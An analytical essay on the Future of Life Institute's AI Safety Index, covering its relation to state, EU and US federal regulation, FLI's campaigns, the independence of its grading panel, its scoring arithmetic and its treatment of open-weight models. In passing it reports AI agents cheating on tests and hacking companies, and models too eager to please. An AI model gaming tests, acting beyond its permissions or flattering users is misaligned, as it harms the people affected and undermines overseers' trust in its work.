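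Tegmark was right that in December 2025 no American law required a developer to get permission before releasing a model. But developers were already liable in court for harm their products caused, and California had passed SB 53, which was due to take effect within weeks. When Ball told him in their debate that there were "tons of binding regulations", Tegmark narrowed his claim to rules that stop a company from launching a product.

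The comparison has become less accurate since then:

| Measure | What it requires or did | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), in force from January 2027 | Similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Independent audits | No |
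| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks | No |
| US federal action, June 2026 | The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | In effect, for a few weeks |

The federal action came closest to Tegmark's health inspector. The Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners so that the government could assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). The government had shown that it could hold back a model, but it had acted on national security grounds, not under a safety standard that companies could prepare for as a restaurant prepares for an inspection. By October, President Trump was calling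 on the industry to police itself (KQED, *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, 2026).

### What the Index offers policymakers

In its two-page summary of the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to help policymakers and the public recognise empty commitments.

For each domain, FLI's staff now list the relevant provisions of the EU's code of practice for AI developers and of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so an official can compare a company's conduct with those provisions. Reviewers receive the list as background and do not have to grade by it, so a low grade does not mean that a company has broken the law. FLI also asks regulators where clearer disclosure rules or more precise indicators would make the Index more useful to them.

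It is much less clear whether officials use the index. The Future of Life Institute's page for the Summer 2026 edition lists newspapers and magazines that covered the earlier editions, but no laws, hearings or government reports. Incidents may influence legislators more than grades do. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws explain their sense of urgency by citing reports of AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked companies.

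FLI has access to officials. Its home page shows Tegmark at a policy roundtable hosted by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. In March 2026, DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on a form for reporting AI harms and on training for crisis counsellors. Neither project depends on the Index, so FLI's influence in Florida is not evidence that the grades influence officials.

### Reaching the public

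Letter grades make the Index easy to report because they fit in a headline, as Meta's F did in Tom's Guide in December 2024. FLI also publishes a printable summary and a monthly newsletter with more than 60,000 subscribers. Tegmark and Sabina Nong, the FLI researcher who led the evidence-gathering in 2026, give interviews when a new edition comes out. Comparisons with restaurants, medicines and aeroplanes also make the Index easier to report, because they let people judge AI policy by rules they already accept.

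The format can also work against FLI's message, because a ranking puts some company first even if the reviewers think every company is failing. Krishan opened his article on the Summer 2026 results by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world, though the panel had given it a C+. One reviewer warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer than the alternatives although they hardly differ on the largest risks.

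### The Superintelligence Statement and the 2026 campaigns

FLI runs the Index alongside campaigns that ask for much more than better company practices:

| Project | Main audience | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, since December 2024 | Companies | Specific improvements at each company |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Governments and the public | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
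| Protect What's Human, February 2026 | Voters, at first in five states | State and federal AI safety rules |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Lawmakers and companies | The same ban, safety testing, independent oversight and liability |

By December 2025, more than 120,000 people had signed the Superintelligence Statement, including the chief executive of Z.ai. Protect What's Human is an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. It began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, where FLI saw strong public support for regulation (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the most detailed of the four. It would require companies to test chatbots before release, "like drugs", for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and calls for criminal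 penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

FLI has also opposed attempts to override state laws. In a March 2026 statement, it called federal preemption without meaningful guardrails "another handout to Big Tech". OpenAI wants a single national regime, but its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes building on the state laws and having the federal government lead the testing of the most advanced systems. This proposal makes it harder to say that companies simply resist regulation, although the Index's reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53 and for changing its position on the Illinois bill within a month.

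The Index only partly supports the Superintelligence Statement. Low marks for existential safety are evidence that companies do not know how to control superintelligence, which is relevant to the Statement's first condition but not to its second, public support. The FDA proposal also lacks a public support condition. An agency would approve any system that passed its tests, but under the Statement even a provably safe superintelligence would have to wait until the public wanted it.

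### If the grades rose

Tegmark told Tech Brew that companies were taking the Index more seriously and had made some improvements, and in the same interview he called for an FDA for AI. An opponent of regulation could use the first claim against the second by arguing that if grades rise under public pressure, that pressure may be enough.

The effect of higher grades on the case for binding regulation would depend on why they rose and which companies improved. If companies improved because SB 53 or the EU AI Act required it, the case would be stronger. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind improved, the case would weaken very little, since any company with a sufficiently capable model could cause a catastrophe, and the most careless company therefore matters more than the average. FLI's argument would be much weaker if every company earned high marks for existential safety without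 legal pressure and kept burdensome promises even when rivals did not. No edition has come close to that result. FLI does not appear to have said what grades would persuade it that voluntary measures were working, so critics can reasonably suspect that it would treat any result as a reason for regulation.

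## Whether an advocacy group can run an independent assessment

How much it matters that FLI has a policy agenda depends on how far it can influence the results. The Future of Life Institute calls the Index "impartial", and outside reviewers do assign all the grades. But FLI makes most of the decisions that come before the grading:

| Decision | Who decided in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which companies to grade | FLI, mainly from a public leaderboard of AI models, with at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia |
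| Which domains and indicators to use | FLI |
| What evidence to collect and what to ask in the survey | FLI |
| Who sits on the panel | FLI |
| What each letter grade means in each domain | FLI |
| Each company's grade in each domain | The reviewers |
| How much each indicator counts within a domain | The reviewers |
| How much each domain counts | FLI, which weights all six equally |

Even the choice of companies affects the findings. FLI probably added Mistral because of the regional rule, and it then reported as a key finding that Europe's top AI company had come last. It also reported that the three failing companies came from three different regions. One of them, DeepSeek, had no model in the leaderboard's top ten when FLI made its selection, but FLI kept it for one more edition because DeepSeek was still investing in advanced research.

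FLI says it used the same search protocols and standards of evidence for every company, but the evidence sheets it gives reviewers contain some of its own opinions. In the sheet on existential safety, FLI writes that Anthropic has arguably become "the leading driver of the superintelligence race". It also writes that it found "no explicit strategy" for controlling advanced AI at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The panel's verdict on all three was "no explicit safety strategy". The reviewers may have reached that view independently, but their wording is very close to FLI's.

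FLI publishes these sheets, so outsiders can check the panel's criticisms against them. For example, the reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the sheet lists OpenAI's position on the bill as "no public stance". It also describes a letter in which OpenAI urged California's governor to follow federal and global rules instead of adding the state's own. A reviewer could fairly read that letter as opposition, though some readers may disagree.

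### FLI's views in the criteria

Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall score. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it, and justifies the domain by citing experts who call for such planning. Some of those experts also grade companies for the Index. The institute cites *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, sat on the first panel. Three of his co-authors, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell, are current reviewers.

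The domain is less unusual than FLI makes it sound. California and New York require developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a Chinese policy framework calls for preventing losses of control that could threaten human survival. But FLI's standard is much more demanding. FLI wants companies to publish plans that are "highly likely" to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, and it gives an A only to strategies with quantitative safeguards. It found that none of the nine companies had published a quantitative plan.

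Anthropic would have received a B- overall in Summer 2026, instead of a C+, without its D+ for existential safety. Its six domain letter grades (C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+) average 2.55, and the five without the D+ average 2.80. FLI published a score of 2.66 because it averages the unrounded figures.

Working back from the published scores gives a better estimate for each of the top four companies. The results are ranges because each letter covers a range of scores:

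| | Published score | Without existential safety | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85–2.93 | Rises from C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40–2.48 | Rises from C to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15–2.21 | Stays at C |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44–1.58 | Stays at D+ |

Including the domain lowers all four scores but leaves the companies in the same order. FLI's decision to include it therefore matters more for the claim that the whole industry is doing badly than for the ranking.

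FLI's views also enter the index through four of the ten indicators for information sharing. These cover whether a company has endorsed the Superintelligence Statement, whether it answered FLI's survey, whether its leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risk, and what positions it takes on AI legislation. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall score, and a company that went from an F to an A on one of them would gain about 0.07 points. The same change on all four would add 0.27, nearly a full grade step.

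Reviewers can choose other weights, and they seem to have given the first two little weight. Z.ai's chief executive signed the Statement and the company answered the survey, yet it got a D for information sharing. Alibaba Cloud did neither and also got a D. Anthropic earned the highest grade in the domain, a B+, although none of its leaders had signed.

The indicator on legislation is harder to defend. FLI's grading scale requires a company to advocate "publicly and legislatively" for stronger safety standards to get an A for information sharing. Mixed or neutral positions correspond to a C. A company that disclosed everything but opposed a badly drafted bill would not get an A.

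FLI has good reason to record companies' lobbying, since a company that promises safety in public while fighting safety laws is misleading people. But FLI campaigns for such laws itself, so grading companies on their lobbying rewards them for taking its side. This criticism is fair, and FLI could answer it by reporting companies' positions on legislation without grading them.

### The reviewers' own views

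Axios pointed out that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI, and named Russell, Krueger and Maharaj. Several reviewers have also supported FLI's campaigns or similar ones. Russell and Yi Zeng, a professor at Renmin University of China, signed the pause letter, as Bengio did. Russell also signed the Superintelligence Statement, and the panel considers whether companies have endorsed it. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk that several AI executives signed.

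Sneha Revanur's group, Encode, published a joint open letter with FLI in October 2023 calling for AI licensing. Encode also co-sponsored SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, and FLI's evidence sheets cover the American companies' positions on both bills.

FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Most are academics, and none of their biographies lists a current job at a graded company. Some are also known for work on present-day harms. Encode campaigns against algorithmic bias, and Maharaj raised the problem of psychosis in long-term chatbot users in FLI's announcement of the Winter 2025 edition. One reviewer has also challenged a standard idea in AI safety research, arguing in 2026 that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because some of the worst harms so far came from models that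 were too eager to please.

It would also be odd to exclude experts because their work has led them to worry about AI. Some people outside the panel have reached similar conclusions. John McDermid, a safety engineering specialist and director of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, found the first edition's low grades "not surprising" because companies' frameworks relied on testing finished models instead of designing them to be safe (CfAA, 2024). He added that this was an oversimplification, and that AI in physical systems such as aircraft needs stricter safeguards than a general online tool.

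*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also gave low scores to the frameworks of twelve companies. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. This check is less independent than McDermid's, because the researchers work at SaferAI, and FLI's panel used SaferAI's indicators and evidence in its own scoring.

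FLI does not appear to have recruited anyone known for doubting that AI could cause a catastrophe, and a single sceptic could change a grade. If one of five reviewers grading existential safety gave Anthropic a B instead of a D+, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.06, enough to move it from a C+ to a B-. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see whether the reviewers were divided. It could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anyone.

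### Ties to the graded companies

Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 and served on its scientific advisory board. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month his company xAI was incorporated. But FLI has not depended on his money since at least 2021, when Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin donated cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. The grades show no sign of favouritism, since xAI got an F in Summer 2026.

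FLI also has ties to companies with better grades. Co-founder Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Another co-founder, Victoria Krakovna, is a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. Neither is on the panel. Anthropic also came first on AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran on his own, so its lead in the Index can be explained without a conflict of interest.

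Some of the reviewers have ties too. Russell served on FLI's advisory board alongside Musk and received one of the research grants funded by Musk's donation. In December 2024 Revanur's organization, Encode, asked to file a court brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Revanur was already on the panel, which graded both OpenAI and xAI.

None of this shows that anyone graded unfairly, but FLI should disclose it. In 2024 FLI mentioned that one reviewer, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, had been a visiting researcher at Google. But its 2026 biography of Russell leaves out his advisory role at FLI, and its biography of Revanur leaves out Encode's work with FLI and Encode's involvement in the OpenAI case.

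FLI holds the companies to a higher standard. Its 2026 survey asked them to describe their financial and governance ties to outside evaluators, and the evaluators' commercial dependence on them. The Index's reviewers also said that payments from OpenAI and Google DeepMind limited the independence of those companies' outside testers. FLI would come closer to the standard it sets for the companies if it published a short declaration of interests for each reviewer.

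### Open-weight models

Mistral complained that the Index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It also told Axios that a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models are a check on it. FLI cannot easily dismiss this argument, because its own criteria include how companies will prevent extreme concentrations of power.

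Openness counts both for and against a company in the Index. In its evidence sheets, FLI credits Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with giving safety researchers "de facto deep access" to their models. But one of the nine indicators for current harms measures whether companies stop users from removing safeguards by retraining a model, and it is very hard for a company to stop them once the model is on their own computers.

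This puts Mistral at some disadvantage but does not explain its last place. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both scored higher than xAI. Mistral has signed an international pledge to publish a safety framework but has not published one.

Tests of how models behave also suggest that the low grades reflect more than FLI's choice of indicators. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in a new tracker's comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. Mistral could reply that its customers add their own controls, which tests of the model alone would miss.

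Mistral has a stronger case on the indicator for public messaging. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics". *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mensch also said the American safety debate had served as a cover for his rivals' negligence. FLI's criteria lower a company's score for dismissing catastrophic risk, so if Mensch is right about the risk, Mistral is losing marks for an accurate statement.

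### Openness is easier to grade than safety

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviews earlier attempts to score AI companies and concludes that a lack of transparency about internal practices limits them all. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, argued that Stanford's transparency index gave too much weight to things that companies can fix on paper without making real changes.

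FLI's Index has the same weakness. Only four of its 37 indicators are external benchmarks that measure how models behave, and with equal weights they would make up about 7% of the overall score. Some other indicators draw on court cases and press reports, but many rely on what companies publish or tell FLI. Z.ai said in its survey answers that it had an internal strategy for existential safety, but reviewers had not seen the strategy and could not assess it. The company got an F in that domain.

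Disclosure does not always help a company, though. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that some of the testing came after broad internal use. The reviewers criticised it for this, although it still led the risk assessment domain.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges these limits. It says benchmark results should be treated as a floor, because they miss harms such as self-harm linked to chatbots and damage to education. It also concedes that its focus on documents may lead it to undervalue safety culture, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting reviewers choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent.

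These admissions make the Index easier to interpret, but a careful company that says little can still score worse than a less careful one that publishes a lot. A publisher with no policy agenda could drop the indicators that favour FLI's positions and choose a more varied panel, though it would also have to grade companies largely on what they chose to reveal.
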